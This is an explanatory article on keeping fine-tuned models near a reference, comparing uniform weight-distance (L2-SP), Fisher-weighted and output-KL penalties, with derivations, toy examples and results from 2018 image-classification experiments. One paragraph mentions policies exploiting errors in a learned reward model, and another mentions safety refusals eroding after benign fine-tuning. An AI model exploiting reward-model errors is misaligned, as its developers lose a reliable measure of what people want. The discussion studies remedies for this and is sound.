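# Penalising distance from reference weights, and its link to output KL divergence through the Fisher metric

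## Two ways to keep a model close to its reference

In machine learning, anchoring is any penalty or constraint that keeps a model near an earlier version of itself during further training. The earlier version, called the reference model, is a frozen copy kept for comparison. The two models can be near each other in their weights, the numbers inside each model, or in the probabilities they give to the same outputs, which people usually compare using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For small changes, the Fisher information matrix relates the two measures. For large changes, a model can be close to its reference by one measure and far from it by the other, so it matters which one the penalty uses.

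### Weights, logits and training

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts them one at a time. Its weights, written together as one long vector θ, are the adjustable numbers in its arithmetic. From the text so far the model computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

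p(i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

If the three tokens in a vocabulary have logits of 2, 1 and 0, the next-token distribution gives them probabilities of about 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens, each given the ones before it, gives the probability of a whole response. Reinforcement learning researchers call the resulting distribution over responses a policy, written π. The reference model has weights θ0 and policy π0.

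Pretraining adjusts the weights so that the model gives high probability to a vast body of real text. Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights and continues training on a smaller, more specific dataset, usually with the same loss, the negative log probability of the correct next token. In *Finetuning*, a set of lecture notes from Columbia University, Hewitt and Ma argue that the starting point matters because fine-tuned weights stay close to the pretrained ones and so keep what the model learned in pretraining. They observe that a large network can usually reach a training loss near zero from random weights too, so easier optimisation cannot be the whole explanation. Suppose the training data pair universities with their locations, and one pair links the University of Pennsylvania to Philadelphia. Asked afterwards about Pennsylvania State University, a network that began from random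 weights might well answer Philadelphia too. A pretrained network is more likely to answer State College, because it learned that fact in pretraining and fine-tuning mostly taught it the format of the reply.

Reinforcement learning trains a model on scores instead of example answers. The model generates a response, some procedure scores it, and the update makes high-scoring responses more probable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from a reward model, a second network trained to predict which responses people prefer. For mathematics or code, a program can often check the answer directly. RLHF normally follows supervised fine-tuning on example answers, and the model that fine-tuning produces is the usual reference.

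### Why stay near the reference at all

Further training can damage abilities that nobody meant to change, which is called forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, on mathematics, science questions or tool use, then tested it on unrelated benchmarks of common sense, knowledge, instruction following and coding. Supervised fine-tuning improved performance on the new task but lowered the benchmark scores, and in mathematics even a small gain came with a sharp loss. Reinforcement learning on the same prompts left those scores nearly unchanged, even without an explicit KL penalty. Anchoring is therefore not the only thing that limits forgetting, and a fair test of a penalty has to account for the training method's own effect.

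Safety training is a special case of the same worry. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and customers then fine-tune those models. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) examines models that at first give almost no unsafe answers on a benchmark of harmful requests, but whose refusals break down after fine-tuning on harmless data. Such data contain no examples of refusal either, so the task loss does not directly train the model to keep refusing. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) addresses this problem by adding a KL term to the ordinary fine-tuning loss, with extra weight on the tokens that matter most for safety.

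A learned reward gives another reason to stay close to the reference, largely separate from preserving old skills. The reward model only approximates what people want, and optimising hard against it exploits its errors. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a 2022 experiment in which researchers split a set of human preferences in half and trained a reward model on each half. They optimised a language model against one reward model and tracked its score on the other. After roughly 150,000 training samples, further gains on the first stopped carrying over to the second. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a KL penalty helps because it keeps the policy near the region where the reward model had training data and where the language was already reasonable.

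Staying close to the reference is not always desirable. Hewitt and Ma give the example of fine-tuning a model pretrained mostly on English to translate into Tamil, where the pretraining is still useful but the output distribution should change a great deal. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026) notes that in reinforcement learning, a KL penalty to a fixed model can keep training from reaching the best policy, while removing every restraint often produces incoherent text. Many developers of reasoning models have nonetheless dropped the penalty. Lambert connects this with longer training runs and with rewards that are harder to exploit, and *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) cites several works from 2025 that report better performance without it. How strong the penalty should be therefore depends on how much the new task requires the model to change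 and how much one trusts the reward.

### The anchored objective and its distances

Nearly all anchoring penalties fit one template. Training minimises

L(θ) + λ · D(θ, θ0)

where L is the task loss, D is some measure of distance from the reference, and λ ≥ 0 is a constant that sets the exchange rate between them. At λ = 0 the reference has no influence. As λ grows, the solution moves toward the reference, at least in whatever respect D measures. In reinforcement learning L is minus the expected reward, and the constant usually goes by the name β. One can also forbid D from exceeding a fixed radius; the constant then plays the part of a Lagrange multiplier, the price at which the limit binds.

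The simplest choice of D looks only at the update, δ = θ − θ0. The uniform L2 penalty is

(α/2) · ‖δ‖² = (α/2) · Σ_j (θ_j − θ0_j)²

with the constant α in the role of λ. Every weight counts equally, which is why people also call this penalty isotropic. Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018), in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*, named it L2-SP, where SP stands for "starting point". It differs from ordinary weight decay, which pulls the weights toward zero and so, during fine-tuning, pulls them away from the pretrained values. One practical wrinkle is that a new task may need a new output layer. Those weights have no counterpart in the reference, and Li and colleagues give them a separate penalty toward zero.

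Output KL ignores the weights and compares distributions. Because KL is not symmetric, there are two versions. For an input x and possible outputs y,

forward KL: KL(π0 || π) = Σ_y π0(y|x) · log [ π0(y|x) / π(y|x) ]

reverse KL: KL(π || π0) = Σ_y π(y|x) · log [ π(y|x) / π0(y|x) ]

and in both cases one then averages over a stated set of inputs. Forward KL takes its average under the reference, reverse KL under the model in training. Both are zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise.

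In a toy example, a model's only weights are the three logits from before, 2, 1 and 0, and training moves them to 1, 1 and 1. The update is (−1, 0, 1), which has squared length 2, so the uniform penalty with α = 0.1 is 0.1. The probabilities change from (0.665, 0.245, 0.090) to one third each, giving a forward KL of 0.266 and a reverse KL of 0.309 with natural logarithms. The first token, which was the most likely under the reference, loses half its probability and contributes the largest term to the forward sum. The largest term in the reverse sum comes from the third token, which was unlikely under the reference and gained probability.

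Adding 1 to each of the original logits, 2, 1 and 0, gives an update with squared length 3, which is larger than before. But softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the probabilities do not change and KL is zero in both directions. A real network has many more weights and a more complicated mapping from weights to logits, but there too a longer update can change behaviour less than a shorter one.

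The direction of KL affects which changes are penalised most. Reverse KL, the usual penalty in RLHF, grows large when the new model puts substantial probability where the reference put very little, as Lambert explains. It is infinite if the new model can produce an output to which the reference gives probability zero. Softmax never gives exactly zero, but the probability of a long passage can be extremely small. Forward KL grows large when the new model gives very little probability to outputs that were likely under the reference. Hewitt and Ma use forward KL for supervised fine-tuning. They choose a body of text, compute the divergence between the two models' next-token distributions after each prefix, and add the average to the loss.

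For whole responses nobody can sum over every possible y. Reinforcement learning gets round this by sampling. The model in training writes a response, both models compute the probability of each token in it, and the estimate at each token, in the form that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives, is

log π(y_t | x, earlier tokens) − log π0(y_t | x, earlier tokens)

A single term can be negative, but summing the terms over a response and averaging over many samples gives the reverse KL of the whole response. This method also requires a forward pass through the reference model.

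Output KL also depends on the inputs it is averaged over, whereas ‖δ‖² requires no inputs. A model can match its reference closely on mathematics questions but differ from it on requests for medical advice. A reported KL therefore means little without knowing which inputs were used and in which direction the divergence was computed.

### A fixed reference is not the previous step

The word "proximal" causes a good deal of confusion, because people apply it to two different penalties. One pulls toward the fixed reference θ0 throughout training. The other pulls toward θt, the weights (or policy) at the end of the previous step, and so its target moves along with the model. *NashDreamer* (2026), a paper on learning to play games with hidden information, describes an algorithm that contains both. Each update maximises expected value minus

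α · KL(π || π_magnet) + (1/η) · KL(π || π_t)

where the "magnet" is a fixed policy, π_t is the current one, and η acts as a step size.

The term in π_t limits how far the policy moves in each update, but not how far it moves in total. If a weight moves by 0.1 in the same direction ten times, the squared steps sum to only 0.1, but its squared distance from the start is 1. The magnet term also affects where training ends, because it still pulls on the policy once successive policies coincide, when the term in π_t is zero and exerts no pull. In *NashDreamer*, for example, the magnet is the policy that picks every move with equal probability. With that magnet held fixed, the algorithm converges to an equilibrium in which players still act somewhat at random, rather than to a Nash equilibrium, where neither player could gain by deviating.

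Ordinary gradient descent already contains a distance penalty whose reference point moves at each step. *Mirror Descent Policy Optimization* (2020) describes the general scheme, which minimises a linear approximation of the loss plus a term for distance from the current point. If that term uses half the squared Euclidean distance, the scheme is gradient descent (followed, if there are constraints, by a projection back onto the permitted set), and the learning rate is the inverse of the penalty's strength. This is one way to understand why Hewitt and Ma regard a small learning rate as perhaps the best intuition for how fine-tuning stays near its start. However, a small learning rate only tends to keep the model close, and enough small steps can still move it far away.

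Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, also restrains each step relative to the policy that generated the current batch of responses. Once the probability ratio between the new and old policies leaves a narrow band in the direction the update favours, clipping removes any gain from moving it further. Language-model training often combines this with a KL penalty to a fixed reference. Lambert points out that many such runs take only one gradient step per batch, so clipping never takes effect and the fixed-reference penalty restrains the model instead. Tülu 3 was a partial exception: it used four update iterations per batch for its 8- and 70-billion-parameter models and one for its 405-billion-parameter model.

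Papers do not always distinguish between a fixed reference and the previous policy. *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) defines a penalty toward a "fixed reference policy" but says this is typically the previous policy. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), the controlled experiments start from scratch, so there is no earlier model worth preserving, and the KL penalty is measured against the policy that generated the latest samples. Removing the penalty made the baseline algorithm collapse when rewards were sparse, which is evidence about training stability but not about forgetting. An intermediate scheme keeps the reference fixed for a stage and then replaces it with the current policy. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that such resets worked better than keeping the original reference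 and steadily weakening the penalty. However, each reset weakens the claim to preserve the original model, for which the fixed θ0 is the relevant target.

### Three choices of distance

Once the reference is fixed, we still have to choose D. One option is to penalise the squared length of the update δ, which takes little compute and assumes nothing about which weights matter. Another is to penalise ½ δᵀFδ, where the Fisher matrix F measures how sensitive the outputs are to movement in each direction in weight space, so movement that barely changes the outputs is penalised only slightly. The last option is to penalise output KL itself, because the goal is to preserve behaviour, which can be measured directly.

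How much the choice of penalty matters depends partly on how unequally the weight directions affect the outputs. If every direction altered the outputs by about the same amount, F would be close to a multiple of the identity matrix, and the uniform and Fisher-weighted penalties would agree up to a constant. The size of the update also matters, because the quadratic form approximates KL only near θ0, and useful training may well move the weights further than that. Only experiments can show which of these distances, measured after training, best predicts whether the model keeps its old behaviour.

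## Why a small change in weights gives a Fisher-weighted KL

For a small update δ, output KL in either direction is approximately

½ δᵀFδ = ½ Σ_j Σ_k F_jk δ_j δ_k

where F is the Fisher matrix at the reference weights and ᵀ marks a transpose. The uniform L2 penalty has the same form, with α times the identity matrix in place of F, and so contains no terms that combine two different weights.

This link comes from statistics. In 1945 Rao used Fisher's matrix to define a distance between probability distributions of the same family. Kullback and Leibler introduced their divergence in 1951 and showed that for neighbouring distributions it reduces to a quadratic form in Fisher's matrix. Amari brought the idea into neural-network training in the 1990s with the natural gradient. *Revisiting natural gradient for deep networks* (Pascanu and Bengio, 2013) describes each step of the method as taking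 the direction that lowers the loss most for a fixed small amount of KL. The method measures that KL from the current model, not from a fixed reference.

For a model with softmax outputs, the derivation first relates KL to a change in the logits, then relates that change to the weight update.

### From logits to KL

Take one input. Let z be the reference model's logits for the next token and p the probabilities that softmax computes from them. The log-sum-exp function is

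A(z) = log Σ_j exp(z_j)

and taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives log p_i = z_i − A(z). Now suppose training changes the logits to z + u and the probabilities to q. Forward KL is then

KL(π0 || π) = Σ_i p_i (log p_i − log q_i) = A(z + u) − A(z) − Σ_i p_i u_i

The derivative of A with respect to z_i is p_i, so the tangent plane to A at z has height A(z) + Σ_i p_i u_i at z + u. KL is the gap between A and this plane at z + u, which is called the Bregman divergence of A. *JuDi* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper on speeding up text generation, uses this identity to compare a small model that drafts tokens with the larger model that checks them.

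A Taylor expansion of A(z + u) starts with A(z), then Σ_i p_i u_i, then ½ uᵀHu, where H holds the second derivatives of A. The first two terms cancel against the ones that the formula subtracts, so the second-order term is the first to survive. The second derivatives of A are p_i(1 − p_i) on the diagonal of H and −p_i p_j elsewhere, which in matrix notation is diag(p) − ppᵀ. This is the Fisher matrix in logit space, and it gives

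KL ≈ ½ uᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)u = ½ [ Σ_i p_i u_i² − (Σ_i p_i u_i)² ]

The expression in square brackets is the variance of the change in a token's logit, with the token drawn from the reference distribution. KL is about half this variance. The variance is zero when every logit changes by the same amount, as it should be, because such a change leaves the distribution the same. A change to the logit of a very unlikely token contributes little, because it is weighted by the token's probability.

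Sun and colleagues also write the same quantity as a sum over pairs of tokens, ½ Σ_{i<j} p_i p_j (u_i − u_j)². In the earlier example, the logits 2, 1 and 0 became 1, 1 and 1, so u = (−1, 0, 1). The first and second tokens contribute 0.081, the first and third 0.120, and the second and third 0.011. The total is 0.212, well below the exact forward KL of 0.266 and reverse KL of 0.309, because a change of 1 in a logit is too large for the approximation to be accurate. With a tenth of that change, the formula gives 0.00212, within about 5% of the exact values of 0.00218 and 0.00224.

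### From weights to logits

The Jacobian J is a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary and one column for each weight. Each entry is the rate at which one logit changes as one weight changes. For a small update u ≈ Jδ, and substituting this into the logit formula and averaging over inputs x gives

KL ≈ ½ δᵀFδ, with F = E_x[ Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J ]

Here J and p both depend on the input, and both take their values at θ0.

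A network's logits are not linear in its weights, so u ≈ Jδ leaves out terms of order δ² and above. KL has no linear term in u, so these omitted terms change KL only at order δ³ and above, while the result we keep is of order δ². F is therefore the exact matrix of second derivatives (the Hessian) of output KL at the reference weights.

Martens (2014), in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*, writes the Hessian of a loss as the sum of two terms. The first is JᵀH_L J, where H_L is the Hessian of the loss with respect to the logits. The second multiplies the network's curvature by the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits. For KL to the reference, this gradient is q − p, which is zero at θ0, so the second term vanishes. For an ordinary task loss, the second term vanishes at a general point only if the model already fits every example or the network has no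 curvature there. Otherwise, dropping it is only an approximation.

Like output KL, F depends on the choice of inputs. If a weight has almost no effect on the outputs for those inputs, its entries in F will be close to zero, and the quadratic form will barely penalise changes to it. Pascanu and Bengio note that the input distribution can be chosen to emphasise certain kinds of input. The inputs don't need labels, since the formula uses only the model's own probabilities.

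### The usual definition of the Fisher matrix

Statistics textbooks usually define Fisher's matrix without mentioning logits. They take the gradient of the log-probability of an output, which they call the score, and average its outer product with itself:

F = E_x E_{y∼π0}[ s sᵀ ], where s = ∇_θ log π(y|x) at θ0

To see that this is the same matrix, let e_y be the vector with 1 in the position of token y and 0 everywhere else. The gradient of log p_y with respect to the logits is e_y − p, so by the chain rule s = Jᵀ(e_y − p). When y is sampled from the model, e_y has mean p, so e_y − p has mean zero and covariance diag(p) − ppᵀ. Multiplying this covariance by Jᵀ on the left and J on the right gives the F of the previous derivation. Martens credits this factorisation to Park and colleagues (2000). *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (2019) explains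 that it is useful in practice because it gives the average over outputs in closed form, without sampling.

Pascanu and Bengio reach the result by another route, expanding KL directly in the weights. The constant term is zero. The linear term contains the average score, which is zero because the probabilities always sum to one:

Σ_y π(y) ∇ log π(y) = Σ_y ∇π(y) = ∇1 = 0

The remaining term is ½δᵀ(−E[∇² log π])δ. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) uses Bartlett's second identity, which equates the matrix −E[∇² log π] with the average of ssᵀ. The identity holds because differentiating log π twice gives ∇²π/π − ssᵀ, and the average of ∇²π/π is the second derivative of the total probability, which is again zero. This argument works for any smooth probabilistic model, with or without a final softmax.

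To first order, a weight change δ changes the log-probability of an output by sᵀδ, where s is the score, and δᵀFδ is the average of the square of this change. Output KL is therefore about half the mean squared change in log-probability. An average of squares cannot be negative, so the Fisher-weighted penalty is never negative, though it may be zero for some updates.

The outputs y used to compute F must come from the model. In *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018) use the quadratic form to keep an image classifier near the weights it had after earlier tasks, but they define F with the labels in the dataset. The two versions of F agree if the model's probabilities match the true frequencies of the labels. Otherwise, as Pascanu and Bengio caution, it is unclear whether the version with dataset labels describes how the output distribution would change.

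### A model with two weights

A very small model makes all of this concrete. It has two possible outcomes and two weights, a and b. The log-odds of the first outcome are

z = 10a + 0.1b

and its probability is 1/(1 + exp(−z)). The reference weights are a = b = 0, so each outcome starts with a probability of one half.

With two outcomes a single logit is enough, and its Fisher information is p(1 − p) = 0.25. The Jacobian is (10, 0.1). Multiplying out gives

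F = 0.25 · [[100, 1], [1, 0.01]] = [[25, 0.25], [0.25, 0.0025]]

Suppose training moves a from 0 to 0.1 and leaves b alone. The quadratic form gives ½ · 25 · 0.1² = 0.125. In the exact calculation, z = 1 and the new probability is about 0.731, so forward KL is about 0.120 and reverse KL is about 0.111. The approximation is about 4% too high for forward KL and 13% too high for reverse KL, even though the probability has moved by 23 percentage points.

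Moving b by 0.1 instead gives a quadratic form of 0.0000125, which is smaller by a factor of 10,000. The uniform penalty is the same for both updates because each has a squared length of 0.01. It would take a step of 10 in b to change the probability as much as a step of 0.1 in a.

The off-diagonal entries of F describe how the effects of two weights combine. If a changes by 0.1 and b by −10, the two changes in z cancel and the model's output stays the same. The diagonal entries alone would give a KL of 0.125 + 0.125 = 0.25, but the cross terms contribute −0.25, so the total is correctly zero. A large network can have many combinations of weights whose changes cancel in this way.

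### Forward and reverse KL part at third order

The derivation in logit space began with forward KL, but reverse KL has the same second-order term, as Martens notes. The difference shows up in the next term. Let Δ_i be the change in the probability of token i. *Manifold-based transformation of probability distributions* (2024) expands both directions in powers of Δ, and the first terms are

forward KL = ½ Σ_i Δ_i²/p_i − ⅓ Σ_i Δ_i³/p_i² + …

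reverse KL = ½ Σ_i Δ_i²/p_i − ⅙ Σ_i Δ_i³/p_i² + …

To third order, reverse KL exceeds forward KL by ⅙ Σ_i Δ_i³/p_i². Dividing by p_i² heavily weights tokens that are unlikely under the reference, so this sum tends to be positive when the new model raises the probability of such a token. This agrees with how reverse KL behaves for large changes. In the three-token example, the gap between the two directions is 0.043 for the full change and about 0.00006 for a tenth of it. The gap shrinks by a factor of roughly 700, while the quadratic form shrinks by a factor of 100.

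In the two-weight model, the cubic terms cancel because the two outcomes start out equally likely and one gains whatever probability the other loses. The gap between 0.120 and 0.111 therefore comes from terms of fourth order and above. If the starting probabilities were unequal, third-order terms would normally contribute too.

The same comparison works for weights. *The Latent Information Geometry of Jet Classification* (2026), a paper on classifying sprays of particles from collisions, identifies the third-order difference with the Amari–Chentsov tensor, which measures how skewed the score s is. For an update δ, this difference is one sixth of the average of (sᵀδ)³. The network's curvature also affects KL at third order, but it adds the same amount in both directions, so it cancels in the difference.

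Many other divergences have the same quadratic form. The α-divergences include the two directions of KL as limiting cases, and the same paper gives F as the second-order matrix for all of them. Puiu (2022), in *Rethinking Exponential Averaging of the Fisher*, uses ½ δᵀFδ for the average of forward and reverse KL. *On power chi expansions of f-divergences* (2019) derives similar series for the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the midpoint between them. The leading term of the Jensen–Shannon series is a quarter of KL's, but the penalty constant can absorb that factor. For sufficiently small updates, therefore, choosing forward or reverse KL makes almost no difference to an anchoring penalty, and the reasons for preferring one direction apply only when updates are large enough for the higher-order terms to matter.

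### What happens when we rewrite the weights

The same set of models can have many parameterisations. In the two-weight model we could store a′ = 10a and b′ = 0.1b, so that z = a′ + b′. The new weights can produce all the same distributions as the old ones, and the output KL between any two of these distributions is unchanged, because KL depends only on the distributions.

The step from a = 0 to a = 0.1 is now a step from a′ = 0 to a′ = 1. Every entry of the new Fisher matrix is 0.25, so the quadratic form is still ½ · 0.25 · 1² = 0.125, but the squared length of the step has risen from 0.01 to 1. A step of 10 along b becomes a step of 1 along b′, and its squared length falls from 100 to 1. The two steps have equal KLs, and they now have equal uniform penalties too, whereas in the old coordinates the penalty was 10,000 times as large for the step along b as for the step along a.

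The general rule follows from the chain rule. Suppose θ = ζ(γ) for some smooth, invertible function ζ, whose Jacobian at the reference is K. A small step δ_γ in the new coordinates corresponds to δ_θ = Kδ_γ in the old ones. The Jacobian of the logits becomes JK, so the new Fisher matrix is KᵀFK, and

δ_γᵀ(KᵀFK)δ_γ = (Kδ_γ)ᵀF(Kδ_γ) = δ_θᵀFδ_θ

Martens proves the corresponding transformation rule for a wider class of matrices of the form JᵀMJ, and shows that the Hessian of the task loss generally does not follow it. The uniform penalty does not follow it either, because it uses the identity matrix in every coordinate system. Among linear changes of coordinates, only rotations and reflections leave Euclidean length unchanged.

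Real networks allow such changes of scale. Many use the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. In a unit that computes w₂ · max(0, w₁x), the weights w₁ = 1, w₂ = 1 give the same output for every x as the weights w₁ = 10, w₂ = 0.1. Moving from the first pair to the second therefore gives an output KL of zero, but the squared length of the update is 81 + 0.81 = 81.81.

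For a finite step, the quadratic form is exactly invariant if ζ is linear, or linear plus a constant shift. Otherwise, a straight step in one set of coordinates is a curved path in the other, and the quadratic form can change. For example, suppose we write the first weight as a = exp(c) − 1. At the reference, c = 0 and the Fisher information for c is 25, the same as for a. A step to a = 0.1 is a step of about 0.0953 in c, so the quadratic form gives 0.114 in c and 0.125 in a. The exact forward KL is 0.120 in both. The two quadratic estimates differ by a third-order amount, which shrinks faster than the estimates themselves as the step gets smaller.

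### From one token to a whole response

So far y has stood for a single token. The log-probability of a whole response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, and KL breaks up in the same way. For a response y_1, …, y_T to an input x,

KL(π0 || π) = Σ_t E_{y_<t∼π0}[ KL( π0(·|x, y_<t) || π(·|x, y_<t) ) ]

where y_<t stands for the tokens before position t. This is the chain rule for KL, and it holds exactly for updates of any size. Each term is the ordinary next-token KL, averaged over the contexts that the reference model itself would write.

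Small differences per token can therefore add up to a large difference per response. If the average KL is 0.001 nats per token (a nat is the unit of KL with natural logarithms), a response of 1,000 tokens has a KL of 1 nat. On average, the new model then assigns responses sampled from the reference a log-probability 1 lower than the reference does. For responses of this length, a penalty on the sum over tokens has the same effect as a penalty on the mean if its constant λ is a thousandth as large.

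The Fisher matrix of the whole response is likewise a sum:

F = E_x Σ_t E_{y_<t∼π0}[ J_tᵀ(diag(p_t) − p_t p_tᵀ)J_t ]

The score of the response is the sum of the scores of its tokens. Squaring that sum produces cross terms between different positions, but they average to zero because each token's score has mean zero given the tokens before it.

For reverse KL, the chain rule takes its contexts from the model in training, which reaches them with different probabilities than the reference does. This changes the KL only by an amount of order δ³, because each next-token KL is of order δ² and the probability of a given context changes by an amount of order δ. Suppose a response consists of two tokens, and the first is A or B with equal probability under the reference. Training raises the log-odds of A by 0.1. It also changes the log-odds of an evenly balanced second token by 0.1 if the first token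 is A, but changes nothing after B. Each changed prediction has a KL of about 0.00125. With contexts from the reference, which produces A half the time, the total is 0.00125 · 1.5 = 0.001875. With contexts from the new model, which produces A about 52.5% of the time, the total is about 0.001906, less than 2% higher.

That argument holds the length of the response fixed while δ shrinks. In a long response, small shifts in context can accumulate, so a quadratic form that is accurate for each next token may be inaccurate for the whole text.

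The interpretation of KL as half a mean squared change also applies to whole texts, which gives a way to estimate KL without computing F. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) computes the log-probabilities of 10,000 excerpts under 1,018 language models. It estimates the KL between any two models as half the variance, across excerpts, of the difference in their log-probabilities. KL is by definition the mean of this difference. The first-order part, sᵀδ, has variance δᵀFδ but mean zero, so KL comes from the remaining terms, which average to about half that variance. The method assumes that both models closely approximate the distribution the excerpts come from.

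The estimated KL from Meta's Llama 3 8B is about 7 nats per excerpt to one fine-tuned derivative and about 139 nats to another, tuned for medicine. The excerpts average 972 bytes, so the estimates are about 0.007 and 0.14 nats per byte. Both use the second-order approximation, and the medical estimate is large enough that it is safer to treat it as a rough distance than as an exact KL.

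## The case for a uniform penalty on weight distance

The uniform penalty ignores the differences between weight directions that the Fisher matrix measures. Li and colleagues expected a Fisher-weighted version of L2-SP to do better, but after testing both, they recommended the uniform one. They argue that pretrained weights are a good first guess for a new task, and that a simple penalty for moving away from them brings most of the benefit.

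### Why the pull should point at the starting weights

When Li and colleagues published their paper, fine-tuning usually used ordinary weight decay, which pulls weights toward zero. This makes sense for a network that starts from random weights, because small weights limit how complicated a function it can learn. A pretrained network's weights already encode useful features, and pulling them toward zero undermines the reason for starting from them. Early stopping keeps fine-tuned weights near their starting values to some extent, but the loss has no term that keeps them there, and some moved far away in Li and colleagues' experiments.

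In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), a network first learned to reproduce a whole image, then trained on only part of it at a time. Adding a penalty that pulled the weights toward zero during the later training increased forgetting. According to the paper, this was probably because the easiest way to shrink the weights was to degrade the parts of the image missing from the current training data. A penalty on distance from the reference weights would have discouraged that degradation.

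L2-SP has two constants. α sets the strength of the pull toward the pretrained weights, and β sets the strength of the separate decay on a new output layer. In the 2018 experiments, cross-validation always selected β = 0.01, but the best α differed between tasks.

The penalty also has a Bayesian interpretation. If the task loss is the negative log-likelihood of the data, then minimising the loss plus a penalty finds the most probable weights under a prior proportional to exp(−penalty). For L2-SP that prior is

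exp(−(α/2)‖θ − θ0‖²)

which is a Gaussian centred on the reference, with variance 1/α for every weight and no correlation between weights. Weight decay corresponds to the same Gaussian centred on zero. If the loss is an average over n examples instead of a sum, the variance is 1/(nα). Keeping the same prior then means lowering α as the dataset grows, so the reference should matter most when data are scarce.

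Li and colleagues also point to shrinkage estimators in statistics, which pull an estimate toward a fixed point. This can improve on the raw fit, and it helps more when the fixed point is close to the true value. They treat this only as an analogy, since a deep network has no single set of "true" weights.

### How far each direction moves

An appendix to the L2-SP paper works out where training ends up if the task loss is roughly quadratic. Let θ* be the weights that minimise the task loss alone, and H the Hessian of that loss at θ*. At the minimum of the loss plus the penalty, the two gradients cancel:

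H(θ̃ − θ*) + α(θ̃ − θ0) = 0

Here θ̃ is the solution. Now take an eigenvector of H with eigenvalue λ_i, which measures how sharply the task loss curves in that direction. (This λ is not the penalty constant of the general template.) Along the eigenvector,

θ̃_i = [λ_i/(λ_i + α)] · θ*_i + [α/(λ_i + α)] · θ0_i

The two fractions sum to one, so the solution is a weighted average of the task optimum and the starting point.

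Suppose α = 0.1, the reference value along some direction is 1, and the task optimum is 3. If the curvature λ_i is 10, the solution is 2.98, so the penalty barely interferes with the new task. If λ_i = 0.001, the solution is 1.02, close to the reference value. Weight decay uses the same formula with zero in place of θ0. It gives 2.97 in the sharply curved direction but 0.03 in the flat one, nearly erasing the pretrained value even though the change does almost nothing for the new task.

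This is probably the best theoretical argument for the uniform penalty. The penalty uses no information about the old task, yet it leaves alone whatever the new task does not need to change. But the formula rests on assumptions that Li and colleagues call highly simplifying, and a large network usually has many minima, so θ* may not be unique. If old abilities depend on the same directions that the new task needs, the formula still allows the weights to move along them.

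### The 2018 experiments

Li and colleagues tested the penalty on image classification, using a ResNet (a convolutional network) pretrained on a large dataset, either ImageNet (objects) or Places 365 (scenes). They fine-tuned it on indoor scenes, dog breeds and Caltech 256, a general set of objects. Each run took 9,000 steps of stochastic gradient descent. They chose the penalty strengths by cross-validation, then repeated the best configuration five times.

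They also measured forgetting by putting the original output layer back on the fine-tuned network and testing it on the source task. Before fine-tuning, the pretrained networks scored 54.7% on Places 365 and 76.7% on ImageNet. In the table below, the source task is Places 365 for the indoor scenes and ImageNet for the rest.

| Target dataset | Target accuracy (%): weight decay | L2-SP | L2-SP with Fisher | Fall in source accuracy (points): weight decay | L2-SP | L2-SP with Fisher |
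|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT Indoors 67 | 79.6 | 84.2 | 84.0 | 24.1 | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| Stanford Dogs 120 | 81.4 | 85.1 | 85.1 | 14.1 | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| Caltech 256, 30 images per class | 81.5 | 83.5 | 83.3 | 15.4 | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Caltech 256, 60 images per class | 85.3 | 86.4 | 86.0 | 16.9 | 3.6 | 3.2 |

L2-SP beat weight decay on every target, by more than the spread between runs (standard deviations were at most 0.5 points). On Caltech 256 the gain fell from 2.0 points with 30 images per class to 1.1 with 60, as the Bayesian interpretation would suggest. Performance on the source task also dropped far less. The weight decay baseline pulls weights toward zero, so the comparison combines the benefit of removing that pull with the benefit of adding one toward the reference weights.

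The Fisher version multiplies each squared weight change by the matching diagonal entry of the Fisher matrix, estimated on the source images. It did no better on the target tasks. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because their objective does not reward accuracy on the source task, so knowing which weights that task depends on is of little use. The Fisher version forgot less in all four rows, but only by 0.4 to 0.6 points. Since Li and colleagues chose α for target accuracy, the table does not show how much source accuracy either penalty could preserve if that were the aim.

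Comparing the penalties at equal strength can make weighting look much better than this. *Sequential Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting in Differentiable Resistor Networks* (2026) simulated networks of adjustable resistors trained on one task and then another. With the same penalty constant, the uniform penalty gave a forgetting score of 0.192, and a penalty weighted by squared gradients gave 0.036. But the weighted penalty also gave a substantially worse loss on the new task, so part of its advantage may come from constraining the network more strongly. The 2018 table is a fairer comparison because the two penalties reach almost the same target accuracy.

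Other results from 2018 support the uniform penalty as a default. Freezing the first layers helped ordinary fine-tuning considerably, but plain L2-SP did better than weight decay with any number of layers frozen. Penalties on absolute rather than squared distance tend to leave some weights exactly at their old values. They did poorly, partly because gradient descent works badly on them at the starting point. On street-scene segmentation, where the network labels every pixel, L2-SP raised average overlap with the correct regions from 68.1 to 68.7 for one network and from 72.0 to 73.2 for another.

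Li and colleagues also measured how well each unit's original activation predicted its activation after fine-tuning. With L2-SP, the R² was very close to 1 in the first layers and still around 0.6 in the deepest ones, while with weight decay some important changes had already appeared in the first layers. For these tasks, at least, staying near the old weights preserved much of what the units computed.

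### Cost and coverage

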